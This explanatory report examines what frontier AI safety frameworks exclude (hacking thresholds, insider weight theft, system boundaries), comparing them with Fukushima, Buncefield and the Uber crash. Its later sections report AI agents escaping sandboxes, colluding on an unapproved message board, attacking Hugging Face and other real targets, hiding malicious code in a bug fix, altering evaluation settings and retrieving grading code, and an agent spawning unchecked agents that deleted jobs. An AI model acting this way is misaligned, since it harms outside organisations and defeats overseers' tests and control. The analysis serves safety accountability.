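| Meta | 2025 | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattack | Manipulation; automated research; loss of control |
| xAI | August 2025 | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattack; loss of control | Automated research |
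| Zhipu AI (China) | None found in SaferAI's study | Nothing | Everything |

Meta and xAI may have changed their lists since 2025. Some entries in the last column also need qualifying. For example, OpenAI treats nuclear and radiological weapons and several forms of loss of control as research topics and sets no thresholds for them.

Zhipu AI promised a safety framework at the Seoul summit but had not published one when *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) compared the industry's documents. Two other Chinese developers, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had neither promised nor published one. A company without a framework has declared no exclusions, so a reader cannot tell which dangers it has considered.

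### How companies justify the gaps

The researchers did this work at SaferAI, which rates how AI companies manage risk. They scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion could range from 0% (the framework does not mention the practice) to 100%. The median company scored 18% overall. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere, a Canadian developer, came last with 8%. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would have reached 51%. On identifying risks, which made up a quarter of the total, the median was 16% and OpenAI scored highest with 32%.

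Criterion 1.1.2 reads "Exclusions are clearly justified and documented". A company can meet it without excluding anything, by covering all the main risks in the research literature and breaking loss of control down into more specific dangers. Otherwise it has to give a strong reason for each risk it leaves out, based on published research, its own threat modelling or the judgement of named outside experts. It earns further credit for listing harms it might monitor later and stating exactly what would make it start.

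OpenAI scored 50% on this criterion. Anthropic and G42, an Abu Dhabi company, scored 25%, though SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework. Google, Meta, NVIDIA and Cohere scored 10%, and Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Magic and Naver scored zero.

Google's 10% score is hard to reconcile with the checklist. According to Stelling and colleagues, Google was the only company to cover all four kinds of risk they suggest, and it stood out for breaking loss of control down into parts. That seems to meet the criterion in the first way. Perhaps the scorers found the breakdown not detailed enough, but a reader who sees only the score could easily conclude that Google leaves out a lot.

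Cohere, by contrast, states its exclusions plainly. It leaves out radiological and nuclear risks, and the risk of models that act or copy themselves autonomously, because it considers the research on them immature and lacking clear threat models. This is the "not yet analysable" reason for an exclusion.

OpenAI and Meta instead publish tests that a risk must pass to be listed. It has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing dangers, and either sudden or impossible to reverse. Neither company explains which test each excluded harm fails, so readers can't tell a harm the company judged mild from one it couldn't measure, even though the second might be very large.

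In the study, none of the twelve companies scored above 10% for committing to open-ended testing before release, in which staff or outsiders try to discover new dangers rather than check for known ones. Amazon and G42 indicated that their testing might turn up new risks, and NVIDIA that it might test for "emerging risks", but none of the three described a process for doing so. This matters because a company can justify excluding a hazard only after noticing it.

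The study's main limitation is that it scores what companies write rather than what they do. For example, xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without a model card. A careful company that publishes little would get a low score. The study also checks whether a process exists without judging its quality, so a company could earn marks for a well-documented reason that turns out to be wrong.

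### Anthropic's choice of threats

The study assessed a May 2025 edition of Anthropic's policy. The company explained its choices more fully in an appendix to its February 2026 Risk Report, which covers four priority threats, none of which is cyberattack. One is known chemical and biological weapons made by individuals or small groups with limited resources, and another is new ones made by better-resourced teams. The other two are automated research and sabotage by AI models.

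In the appendix, Anthropic argues that concentrating on a few risks will produce stronger safeguards, some of which will also work against other dangers, than spreading its staff across many. It chooses the few by four criteria:

- The threat combines high potential damage with a high likelihood of that damage.
- AI clearly adds to the risk beyond what other technologies and background conditions already create.
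- The scenario holds up against historical comparisons. Attacks that have been rare or less damaging in the past get lower priority, unless there is a specific reason to expect AI to change the pattern.
- Other factors favour it, such as whether work on this threat would prepare the company for others, and whether the danger would arrive with little warning.

The appendix does not apply these criteria to cyberattacks. It mentions cyberattacks only as an example of work done elsewhere, by the threat intelligence researchers who monitor how attackers use Anthropic's models.

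For the first criterion, Anthropic sometimes roughly estimates expected damages by multiplying the probability of each possible harm by its size and adding the results. The total depends heavily on rare events. Suppose, with invented figures, that hackers using a model have a 90% chance of causing $10 billion of damage in a year, while a biological attack has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $20 trillion. The expected damages are $9 billion for hacking and $20 billion for the biological attack, so the biological attack takes priority. If there is also a 1-in-500 chance that hackers shut down power or payment systems for long enough to cost $10 trillion, hacking rises to $29 billion and ranks first. The appendix includes no estimate for either threat, so outsiders cannot check which one Anthropic thinks has the higher expected damages.

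### The case for leaving cyberattack out

The historical record supports excluding cyberattacks. Criminals and governments have attacked computers for decades and done great damage, but no cyberattack has killed people on the scale of COVID-19, which Anthropic uses as the benchmark for its worst biological scenario. Cyberattacks are also frequent, which gives defenders some warning as attackers improve, while a first engineered pandemic might come with almost no warning.

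Anthropic also does a lot of work on hacking outside its Risk Reports. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, by Anthropic staff Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), sorts a year of real AI-assisted attacks using a public database of attackers' techniques. Anthropic (2026) described abuse of its models between December 2025 and August 2026 in a threat intelligence report that September. It measured how much AI had added to the speed, scale and depth of the attacks, and concluded that AI's help throughout an attack was a more pronounced risk than its ability to write exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). AI-assisted hacking is therefore not a blind spot at Anthropic by this report's definition.

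Anthropic has also acted on hacking risk without a threshold. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, for use in securing important software, because the model was so good at hacking. Anthropic said in the system card that this decision was not based on the requirements of its Responsible Scaling Policy. A defender of the exclusion can point out that leaving hacking out of the policy did not lead to a careless release.

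### The case against

The same episode is also the best evidence against the exclusion. Mythos Preview was the first model Anthropic assessed under the rewritten policy, but the policy did not cover the danger that determined how the company released it. Outsiders could not have worked out from the policy what level of hacking ability would lead to a restriction, and they cannot tell when Anthropic would decide that a restriction was no longer needed.

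OpenAI's framework sets such a level in advance, and the company slowed Astra's release because of it. Axios drew this contrast in its coverage of Anthropic's August report. OpenAI could still change or reinterpret its threshold, but outsiders could hold it to a published standard.

Anthropic's third criterion also looks like a weaker reason for the exclusion than it did in February. It gives low priority to attacks that have historically done less damage, unless AI is likely to change that pattern. Anthropic's own decision to restrict Mythos Preview over its hacking ability is a reason to think AI might change it.

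According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the August Risk Report still had no chapter, rating or threshold for cyberattacks, yet the subject led to more of the document's changes than any other. It affected how Anthropic monitors its own models and protects them from theft, and how long it intends to keep customers' data. Anthropic wants to retain data from its most capable models for 30 days, partly because a hacking campaign can consist of requests that look harmless individually.

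Anthropic even groups hacking with biology as high-risk in the part of the report on distillation, which means training another model on Claude's output. It counts a distillation attack as successful if the attacker obtains roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and the new model improves on the coding, biology and hacking tests that Anthropic considers high-risk.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls it "odd, even now" to leave hacking out of the core threats. thezvi acknowledges an argument that cyberattack is not catastrophic enough on its own, but maintains that in practice Anthropic needs to deal with it. The qualification "on its own" matters because a model that can break into well-defended systems is better placed to escape its developer's control or sabotage an organisation, and Anthropic treats both as priority threats. The exclusion therefore applies mostly to people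 who use a model to hack for their own ends.

In its February report, Anthropic also draws a conclusion broader than its evidence supports. After finding the risk low for each of the four priority threats, it judges that its continued development and release of AI passes "a societal cost-benefit test". Such a test should count the harm from everything the company does, including any hacking its models make easier. Anthropic notes that faster AI progress is a complication it finds hard to analyse, but adds no similar caveat about hacking to that judgement. A safety engineer using Goal Structuring Notation would have to narrow the conclusion or extend the argument supporting it.

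Several Anthropic teams study hacking, and the company held back a model because of it, so it is easier to criticize the company for failing to commit itself than for neglect. Its main safety policy sets no threshold for hacking, so nothing in the policy would oblige the company to do the same next time, when a rival might already be selling something similar. Anthropic could fix this by publishing the level of hacking ability at which it would restrict a model, without giving hacking a full chapter.

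### Harms that fall between categories

Frameworks usually divide dangers by whose intention causes them, a person's (misuse) or the model's (misalignment). Developers build separate safeguards for each. To guard against misuse, Anthropic uses AI classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers, and it vets the customers it exempts from them. To guard against misalignment, it audits its models for dangerous goals and monitors what they do inside the company. But some harms involve both a person's intention and the model's, and some involve neither.

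A test in July 2026 produced an incident that was hard to classify. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, ran a hacking challenge 122 times on several models. It removed some of their usual safeguards and deliberately gave them internet access. The security post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* recounts that a model attacked real targets in ten of the runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and an OpenAI model took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent searched for an open-source project to attack and picked the wrong one. It opened accounts through the anonymity network Tor, submitted a real bug fix with malicious code hidden inside, and used a second account to approve its own change.

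The agent attacked outsiders without being asked to, so this was not ordinary misuse, but it was not obviously pursuing aims of its own either. In its analysis of hacking incidents involving its models, Anthropic calls the actions misaligned but notes that the models kept trying to solve their assigned exercises and sometimes tried to abandon the task. When its researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm and still took offensive actions. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models after the incidents, as it described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

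The test was the main reason Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment, even though it thought its formal arguments probably still supported the lower rating. The excluded harm counted under misalignment, which was on the list, because the model had acted without being told to. No rating would have covered the same attack on the same software if a criminal had ordered it.

In February, Anthropic's description of sabotage included models that make "more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations". By August, the company had renamed this threat "misalignment in high-stakes settings" and, as thezvi points out, explicitly excluded sloppy code and honest mistakes. The new definition covers cases where a reasonable person who fully understood a model's internal computation would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has written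 for Claude. An honest mistake would normally fall outside that definition, however much damage it did.

This line is hard to apply because it requires evidence of why a model acted. In one incident in the August report, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start further agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes that it meant to delete only its own jobs, which would make this a mistake and so outside the definition. But monitoring did not cover the agents, so the company has no record to confirm this.

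Harm can also be a side effect of a goal that seems harmless. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The blogger argues that the break-in could count as intentional, but that most of the damage in the wider episode was incidental, including damage to OpenAI's own training process. On this view, a threat model focused on deliberate sabotage would leave out the most realistic way for the same harm to occur.

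### Misuse combined with misalignment

Other harms require both a malicious person and a misbehaving model. Someone might slip poisoned examples into a model's training data so that it later pursues a hidden goal. A human intends the harm, but the model carries it out without further instructions, possibly inside a company that trusts it. Anthropic's 2025 pilot report would have excluded this case because deliberate human wrongdoing is central to it. The August definitions are broader and include deliberately engineered misalignment, with data poisoning as an example.

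Prompt injection is another combination, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document and an AI agent working for somebody else follows them. Anthropic exempts some vetted customers from its biological classifiers, so an attacker who hijacked one of these customers' agents could in theory use it for weapons work. Vetting would not prevent this, because the customer is not the one misusing the agent.

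Anthropic did analyse this scenario in August, and rated serious help with a biological weapon by this route as extremely unlikely. It argued partly that anyone who could reliably hijack such agents could already make money by using them as free computing for ordinary work. That would be an easier target on a far larger scale, yet no significant operation of that kind is known to have succeeded. This is reasonable evidence against cheap, large-scale hijacking, but weaker evidence against an attack by a government or terrorist group that wants one particular result and doesn't care whether the attack pays for itself.

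The structure of Anthropic's misalignment argument makes such combinations easy to miss. The August report divides the risk into three parts: misalignment the company knows about, unknown misalignment that would show up across many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. It then breaks each part down as follows:

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

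Every case of severe misalignment belongs to exactly one of the three parts, so the sum is complete for misalignment by definition. It leaves out harm from an obedient model with a malicious user, which belongs in another chapter, and harm from an honest mistake. A combined attack can also change the last term. Safeguards that stop 99% of the harm from a misaligned model acting alone may stop much less if an employee helps it by switching off the monitors.

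Google handles part of the problem by treating automated AI research as a risk factor that cuts across categories. It recognises that a model able to speed up this research could cause severe harm through misuse, misalignment or "structural risks", which arise from how society adapts to AI rather than from anyone's intention. Anthropic similarly warns in its February report that automated research could upset the balance of power if people control it, and could lead to catastrophe if the AI doing the research has dangerous goals.

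A developer could check for the rest by pairing the dangers on its list and asking what would happen if both occurred together. Anthropic's four priority threats make six pairs. Adding cyberattack would make ten, and one of the new pairs would be a hacker working with a model willing to go further than the hacker asked.

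## Ruling out events as not credible

A safety document can cover a kind of harm and still leave out the event that causes it. Engineers can't analyse every combination of failures in a system such as a nuclear plant, so in a hazard analysis they screen out scenarios they judge too unlikely or too mild to study. Some use a numerical cut-off, such as one chance in ten million a year, while others rely on expert judgement and call the event "not credible".

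Operators sometimes call an event "not credible" when they think it quite possible but too expensive to defend against. Evidence that the event is common does not rebut an argument about cost, which weakens only if the defence gets cheaper or the possible loss grows. Calling the event "not credible" also hides a decision to accept the risk, which somebody should have made openly.

### How small risks add up

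Suppose an operator wants to keep the chance of a serious accident below one in 100,000 a year, and its analysts drop every scenario less likely than one in ten million. Each dropped scenario uses up less than a hundredth of the target, which seems harmless. But if they drop 200 of them, all just under the cut-off, the total is about:

200 × 1/10,000,000 = 1/50,000

That is twice the target, without counting the scenarios still in the analysis. But it is the worst case. If the dropped scenarios average a tenth of the cut-off, they add up to one in 500,000, a fifth of the target. To guarantee that 200 dropped scenarios add up to no more than a tenth of the target, the analysts would need a cut-off of one in 200 million. They can't do any of these calculations if they have judged the scenarios "not credible" without giving a number.

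The outcome also depends on how finely the analysts divide up events. A flood with a yearly chance of one in a million is ten times the cut-off, so they keep it in the analysis. If they split it into twenty equally likely floods by tide and wind direction, each has a yearly chance of one in 20 million, and they exclude all twenty.

Analysts often get very small probabilities by multiplying larger ones. If each of three backup generators has a one-in-a-hundred chance of failing when needed, the chance that all three fail is one in a million, provided the failures are independent. If the generators are all in the same basement, the chance that all three fail is at least as high as the chance of a flood that disables them all.

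Historical records rarely support such small probabilities directly. If an event is absent from n years of records, the usual 95% upper confidence limit on its yearly probability is about 3/n. Four centuries without a giant wave therefore show only that the yearly chance is below about one in 130. To justify a figure of one in ten million, analysts need a theory of what causes such waves, and that theory may be wrong.

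### Fukushima Daiichi

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the grid connection to Fukushima Daiichi, a nuclear plant on Japan's Pacific coast, and a tsunami then flooded most of its emergency generators and switchboards. Three reactors melted down. The operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), surveyed the water marks and reported in *Result of the investigation on Tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station* that the water reached 14 to 15 metres above the plant's reference level and stood 4 to 5 metres deep around the main buildings. The ground there was therefore about 10 metres above that level, and any wave much higher than the ground would have flooded it.

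The plant's original 1960s design allowed for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, based on the wave that an earthquake in Chile had sent to a nearby port in 1960. TEPCO raised the figure to 5.7 metres in 2002 and to 6.1 metres in 2009 (Dawn reported it as roughly 6 metres after the accident). The 2002 revision used a new method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, which later acknowledged that its members had been criticised for this. The method started from the historical record of earthquakes, which contained no great tsunami earthquake in the part of the ocean trench directly off Fukushima.

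Contrary evidence appeared the same year. In July 2002 the Japanese government's earthquake research headquarters assessed the whole trench and treated a large tsunami earthquake as possible anywhere along it. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers estimated what this would mean for the plant. They modelled an earthquake off Fukushima like the one that struck further north in 1896, which had a magnitude of about 8.3. The modelled wave was more than 10 metres high, according to *TEPCO knew waters could reach 15 meters* (2011). TEPCO did not change its defences. It reported the estimate to the nuclear regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster.

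Older evidence came from a great tsunami that struck this coast in 869. By 2008, seismologists had published models of the earthquake that caused it. TEPCO looked for sand left by the wave and, according to its own chronology (TEPCO, 2011), found none in the south of Fukushima Prefecture. That is some evidence against a huge wave there, but rain, rivers and farming could have removed a layer of sand over eleven centuries.

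After the accident, a TEPCO spokeswoman correctly said that none of the findings had been conclusive. But TEPCO had its own estimate of the possible wave height three years before the tsunami, so faulting the company does not depend on hindsight. Either an 11-metre or a 15-metre wave would have flooded the main buildings, so TEPCO did not need to know which to expect. It had required much stronger proof to add a hazard to the design than to leave one out.

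TEPCO's stated reason was therefore doubt about the evidence, not cost. A sea wall would have been expensive, which may well have affected how much proof managers wanted. But they could have partly protected the plant for much less, for instance by moving some generators uphill or making their rooms watertight. The Onagawa plant, further up the coast, survived a tsunami of about the same height almost undamaged. Its operator had built it on ground nearly 15 metres high.

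Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission made a second exclusion in 1990, when it advised in its design guidance that designers need not consider a long loss of all alternating-current power, the supply that runs a plant's main pumps. It reasoned that workers could be relied on to repair the power lines or the emergency generators in time. The Commission judged a long blackout too unlikely to design for, based on the reliability of the Japanese grid and of backup equipment in ordinary conditions. The United States, by contrast, had begun in 1988 to require every nuclear plant to show that it could withstand a total loss of this supply for a set number of hours.

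The exclusions of waves above 6 metres and of long blackouts depended on each other. If no wave could exceed 6 metres, the generators would stay dry and any blackout would be short. The assumption that blackouts would be short in turn gave engineers less reason to ask what would happen if the sea reached the generators. One wave disproved both assumptions, and the plant went without outside power for more than a week.

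### Buncefield

Early on 11 December 2005, a petrol tank at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London, overflowed. Its gauge had stuck about two hours before the tank was full, and the automatic shut-off failed. Petrol poured over the top for about 40 minutes and broke into droplets as it fell, which let its lighter components evaporate. The vapour formed a cloud about 2 metres deep, which flowed over the wall around the tank and across neighbouring car parks. The cloud exploded at 6.01. The fire engulfed more than 20 large tanks, but nobody died that Sunday morning.

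The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board, which independently supervised the official investigation, published its first full report in July 2006. It found that operators and regulators had assumed the worst accident would be a pool fire, in which escaped liquid burns on the ground inside the containment wall while firefighters get it under control. The operators and regulators did not consider a huge vapour cloud from a storage tank "a sufficiently credible scenario" for decisions about what others could build nearby.

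The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator, made this exclusion when it advised local councils on new buildings. It drew a line around the depot, called the consultation distance, and asked councils to consult it about developments inside the line. Beyond the line some risk remained, but HSE thought it too low to count in a planning decision. The regulator recalculated the distance several times:

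| Year | Distance from the depot | Worst case that HSE assumed |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | 250 m | A major fire inside the wall around a tank |
| 1996 | 190 m | A tank fails suddenly and the burning pool spreads beyond the wall |
| 2001 | 185 m | The largest petrol tank fails catastrophically and the pool burns |

In 1996 HSE assumed a worse accident, in which fuel escaped over the wall, but it still moved the line closer to the depot because it had also changed its policy and methods. The assumed accident was still a pool fire. HSE had revised its calculation but never reconsidered its exclusion of a blast, and refining the heat calculation could not have shown what a blast would do.

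The evidence for the exclusion was mainly a theory about how petrol vapour burns. In the open, hot gas can expand freely, so the flame should produce little pressure unless pipes or other obstacles make the flow turbulent and speed the flame up. Buncefield's car parks had few obstacles, and a commonly used method would have predicted a pressure of 20 to 50 millibars there. The investigators' best estimate of the actual pressure was 700 to 1,000 millibars, at least 14 times as much.

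The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board at first accepted what seemed to be the common view among British experts, that nothing like the Buncefield explosion had happened before. It then learned of other cases, its chairman wrote in a note to the board's *Explosion Mechanism Advisory Group report* of August 2007. By then the board had listed seven somewhat similar incidents between 1962 and 1999, in the United States, Italy, France and Thailand. Four of them began, like Buncefield, with an overfilled petrol tank. In Newark, New Jersey, the vapour ignited 300 metres away in January 1983, the same year HSE set its 250-metre distance.

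The board cautioned that three of the seven sites may have had enough obstacles for the accepted theory to explain the blast, and that the resemblance of the others might be superficial. The earlier explosions also seemed not to have been investigated thoroughly, which helps explain why they had so little influence. Even so, they were a good reason to question ruling out a large petrol cloud as not credible, whatever its exact mechanism. Experts who rule out an event because it has never happened need to have looked for past cases, and here a search of the published literature would have found several.

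The depot's operators left things out for other reasons. They considered a vapour cloud at the bay where road tankers loaded fuel but excluded it as too mild, because they and the regulators judged that it would threaten people outside the site less than a large pool fire would. One operator, Hertfordshire Oil Storage, also failed to pay for a further barrier to stop fuel and firefighting water from leaving the site. The official account, *Buncefield*, traces that failure to the company's board, which took too little interest in the site and was unjustifiably confident in its safety.

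According to the same account, a contractor wrote the operator's safety report, and the board, which met only twice a year, never scrutinised it. The operators' risk assessments did not consider a fire in more than one tank, or the large volumes of fuel and firewater that would follow, although the site operator already knew of such scenarios.

### The insiders Anthropic left out

Anthropic similarly excluded a kind of attacker in its footnote on insiders. The ASL-3 Security Standard is meant to protect a model's weights, the trained numbers that make up the model, so that thieves cannot run a copy without safeguards. In both the March and May 2025 versions of its policy, the company aimed to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", and its list of attackers included "internal employees", a term the footnote qualified.

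| | Version 2.1, 31 March 2025 | Version 2.2, 14 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Insider risk that Anthropic will reduce | "most insider risk" | "basic insider risk" |
| Insiders out of scope | "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" |
| Definition of "sophisticated" | None | Someone who has standing access to systems that process model weights, or can request temporary access |
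| Promised improvements | As part of preparing for ASL-4, the next level | As part of preparing for higher security levels |

Changing "highly sophisticated state-compromised" to "sophisticated or state-compromised" greatly widened the exclusion. Previously, an insider had to be both highly skilled and under a government's control to fall outside the standard. After the change, either was enough. The new definition also based sophistication on access rather than skill, so an ordinary engineer who could request an hour on the right system counted as sophisticated, while a brilliant hacker in another department did not. The standard therefore still covered the employees who would find it hardest to steal the weights, but not those who would find it easiest. Anthropic did not change the main text, so a reader who skipped the footnote would have seen the same promise as before.

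On 22 May 2025, Anthropic put ASL-3 into effect for the first time, with the release of Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model needed this level of protection, but it could not rule that out. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists nation-states and sophisticated and state-compromised insiders among the attackers out of scope.

Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's changelog. ASL-3 applied at two thresholds, and the company argued that neither made these insiders important:

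- At the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the danger came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. A universal jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that reliably defeats its safeguards, was more likely to lead to this than theft was. Few employees could steal the weights, so they did not change the risk much.
- At the threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher, the main danger was sabotage by the model inside the company, which generally does not require anyone to steal it.

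These reasons concern how much the thefts would add to the danger, so they are closest to "too unlikely". Anthropic gave no figure for the cost of protection or the chance of theft, although its statement that the threats did "not warrant protection" sounds like a comparison of costs and benefits.

A weakness of the first argument is that the number of employees who could steal a model limits how many thefts there might be, but not how many people could use a stolen copy. One thief can publish the weights, and anyone with suitable computers can then run them indefinitely. Anthropic can block a jailbreak after discovering it, but it can't recall published weights. Its argument therefore holds only if even one theft followed by publication is unlikely, and the small number of employees with access is only part of the evidence for that.

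The day after the launch, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) accused Anthropic in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* of "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute" so that it could meet its own requirements. He doubted that the change was minor, because nobody outside Anthropic knew how many employees could get access to systems that process the weights. If most of the technical staff could, the exclusion was large. The exclusion could also weaken protection against attackers still on Anthropic's list, since criminal hackers commonly break in by taking over an employee's account.

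Greenblatt also disputed both of the company's reasons. Thieves might take a model for its commercial value, and it could then spread to people who wanted weapons. A model able to do a junior researcher's job could also speed up AI research for whoever stole it, including groups with poorer safeguards. The second objection is stronger, because ASL-3 had to protect every model from the research threshold up to the next threshold, at which a model would dramatically accelerate AI progress.

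Greenblatt also suspected that Anthropic's protections had not met the old standard when the company was about to need them. If so, the real reason was closer to "too costly to defend against", at least in the time available. The dates fit this suspicion but do not prove it. Greenblatt acknowledged that Anthropic might have used temporary measures that met the old standard, and that most other developers had worse policies.

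Anthropic still restricted the excluded insiders' access to the weights. An employee needed a physical security key, a stated reason and a second person's approval to get access, which soon expired. Anthropic had also begun to limit how fast data could leave its secure systems, which makes a file as large as a model harder to smuggle out. These controls would hinder a dishonest engineer as well as a hacker with one stolen account, but they are less useful against two colleagues working together. Because Anthropic had excluded these insiders, it did not have to show that the controls would stop them. The 2026 incidents with contractors involved access to models, not theft of weights, so they do not test Anthropic's reasoning.

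The footnote caused a further dispute in November 2025, over who counts as an insider. Anthropic's models run in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Habryka argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that corporate spies at those companies, whom the standard covered, could reach the machines if an executive told them to. Anthropic's deputy security chief, Jason Clinton, replied that ASL-3 protections applied in every cloud environment. He later pointed to the May change as an answer, but it is one only if an executive at another company counts as an "insider" at Anthropic.

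Habryka and several people he consulted had taken the word to mean Anthropic's own staff. He estimated that Anthropic's reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, while he and others had expected 50 to 100. A member of Anthropic's staff doubted that thousands of people at its partners had authorised access to the weights, but agreed to press for clearer wording in the next version. Anthropic had justified the exclusion on the grounds that few employees could steal a model, but the exclusion had come to cover people it did not employ, and outsiders had no agreed way to count them.

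Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the current version, 3.4, has no such footnote. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. Its recommendation to the whole industry at that level mentions only "opportunistic theft of model weights". At a much higher threshold, where models could automate the work of large research teams, it recommends that developers guard against malicious insiders, even "insiders with maximal levels of access", including the chief executive.

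That recommendation is broader than anything in the 2025 policy, but Anthropic does not commit to following it unilaterally. Its own plan at that threshold is to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the records for suspicious behaviour by staff, among other things. This monitoring may deter a thief or catch one in the act, but it cannot prevent a theft if the alert comes after the weights have been taken. The exclusion of insiders from ASL-3 now appears in the policy only as a changelog entry for May 2025. Someone who reads in the main text that Anthropic is maintaining the ASL-3 protections would have to check the changelog or the 2025 launch report to learn which thieves those protections were not required to stop.

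## Drawing the boundary of the system

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian who was crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that Uber's "system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" (Fortune, 2019).

The car's radar detected Herzberg about 5.6 seconds before the impact. But the software had to classify her before it could predict where she would go, and its classification kept changing between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Streetsblog USA (2019) quotes the NTSB's explanation that this left the system unable to predict her path correctly. The software also failed to assign her the goal of crossing the road, because there was no crosswalk.

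Uber had a second safeguard, a human operator in the driver's seat. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that the operator was probably watching streaming video, and also describes lax management at Uber and limited public oversight. The design's failure to account for jaywalkers was therefore one of several causes. The NTSB described it as something missing from the design, so it looks like an omission rather than an exclusion Uber had declared.

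The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes the driving system as "developmental". Uber was still testing it and had not yet released it. The distinction between testing and release matters a great deal in AI safety frameworks, but it did not protect Herzberg, the pedestrian, who was not taking part in the test.

### What a boundary fixes

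A safety argument for an AI model holds only for the system, users and setting it specifies. The system includes the safeguards around the model, such as its classifiers, so the same model without them is a different system. The users might be the public, employees, contractors or outside testers. The setting includes which other computers the model can reach.

A safety argument that draws a boundary around a system depends on the assumption that the boundary holds. Suppose a developer argues that an agent can't harm anyone during a test because it runs in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no internet connection. The developer needs evidence that the sandbox is sealed. If it isn't, evidence about what happens inside doesn't show that people outside are safe.

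A boundary can also be in the wrong place. If harm starts somewhere the developer never thought of as part of the system, the argument can be correct about everything it covers and still leave out the danger. AI developers had both kinds of failure in the year to August 2026.

### Internal use, development and testing

Google sets out its boundary most explicitly. In version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's requirements depend on where a model is used as well as on which threshold it has reached:

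| Google's requirement | External release | Use inside Google | Further development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse for weapons, hacking or manipulation | Yes | No | No |
| Safeguards at the thresholds for AI research and misalignment | Yes | High-risk uses only | No |
| Adequate security for the model's weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Google explains the first row by saying that its baseline controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, deal effectively with misuse by its own staff, and that further measures are not required "at this stage". Google therefore treats insider misuse as a residual risk, but it publishes only that conclusion and not the assessment behind it.

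The reasoning is sensible if the danger is a person with bad intentions, since far fewer people can use an internal model than a public one. It is weaker if the danger is a model that attacks something without being told to. Google handles that danger under misalignment, where the lower threshold depends on a model's stealth and its awareness of its own situation. Once a model reaches that threshold, Google periodically assesses the risk, including from high-risk internal uses, and adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's reasoning if the risk is otherwise unacceptable. But a model could be very good at hacking without being especially stealthy, and the framework would then not require safeguards on its deployment while it stayed inside Google.

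Google also carries out its full capability assessment before a model's first external release. It runs its risk process on various versions during development, so internal models get some scrutiny. The footnote that lets Google skip the full assessment for a few trusted testers is more concerning. Keeping the group small eases worries about misuse by testers but offers no reassurance about what the model itself might do during the test.

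Anthropic's Risk Reports cover every publicly released model, but they must cover an internal model only if Anthropic decides it could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of models in an earlier report. At a minimum, this includes any model the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Greater ability with biological weapons would not by itself bring an internal model into scope.

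OpenAI's framework extends safeguards against hacking to development only at the Critical threshold, so its boundary depends on the level of danger. The companies' definitions of "internal deployment" are disputed, but the trouble in July 2026 started in the hacking test, a setting that receives less attention in all three frameworks.

### The break-ins of July 2026

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The agents were taking a test of hacking ability inside a sandbox OpenAI had sealed. They escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, then reached the computers that run Hugging Face's live service.

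OpenAI and two independent research firms published technical reports on the rogue AI attack on Hugging Face on 26 August. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) described their main findings and listed what OpenAI had still not disclosed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored.

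So the isolation between the agents failed, as did the containment around them. On 19 July, according to an OpenAI account that thezvi quoted in *AI #195* (2026), five agents also ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers, changed the settings of evaluations and retrieved private grading code. The agents under test had therefore interfered with evaluations that are supposed to supply evidence for the company's safety argument.

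OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its records of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents. In each, Claude reached the internet from, or while interacting with, a test environment run by Irregular, an outside company that evaluates Anthropic's models, and then gained unauthorised access to the production infrastructure of a different organisation. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler counts six affected runs across the three incidents.

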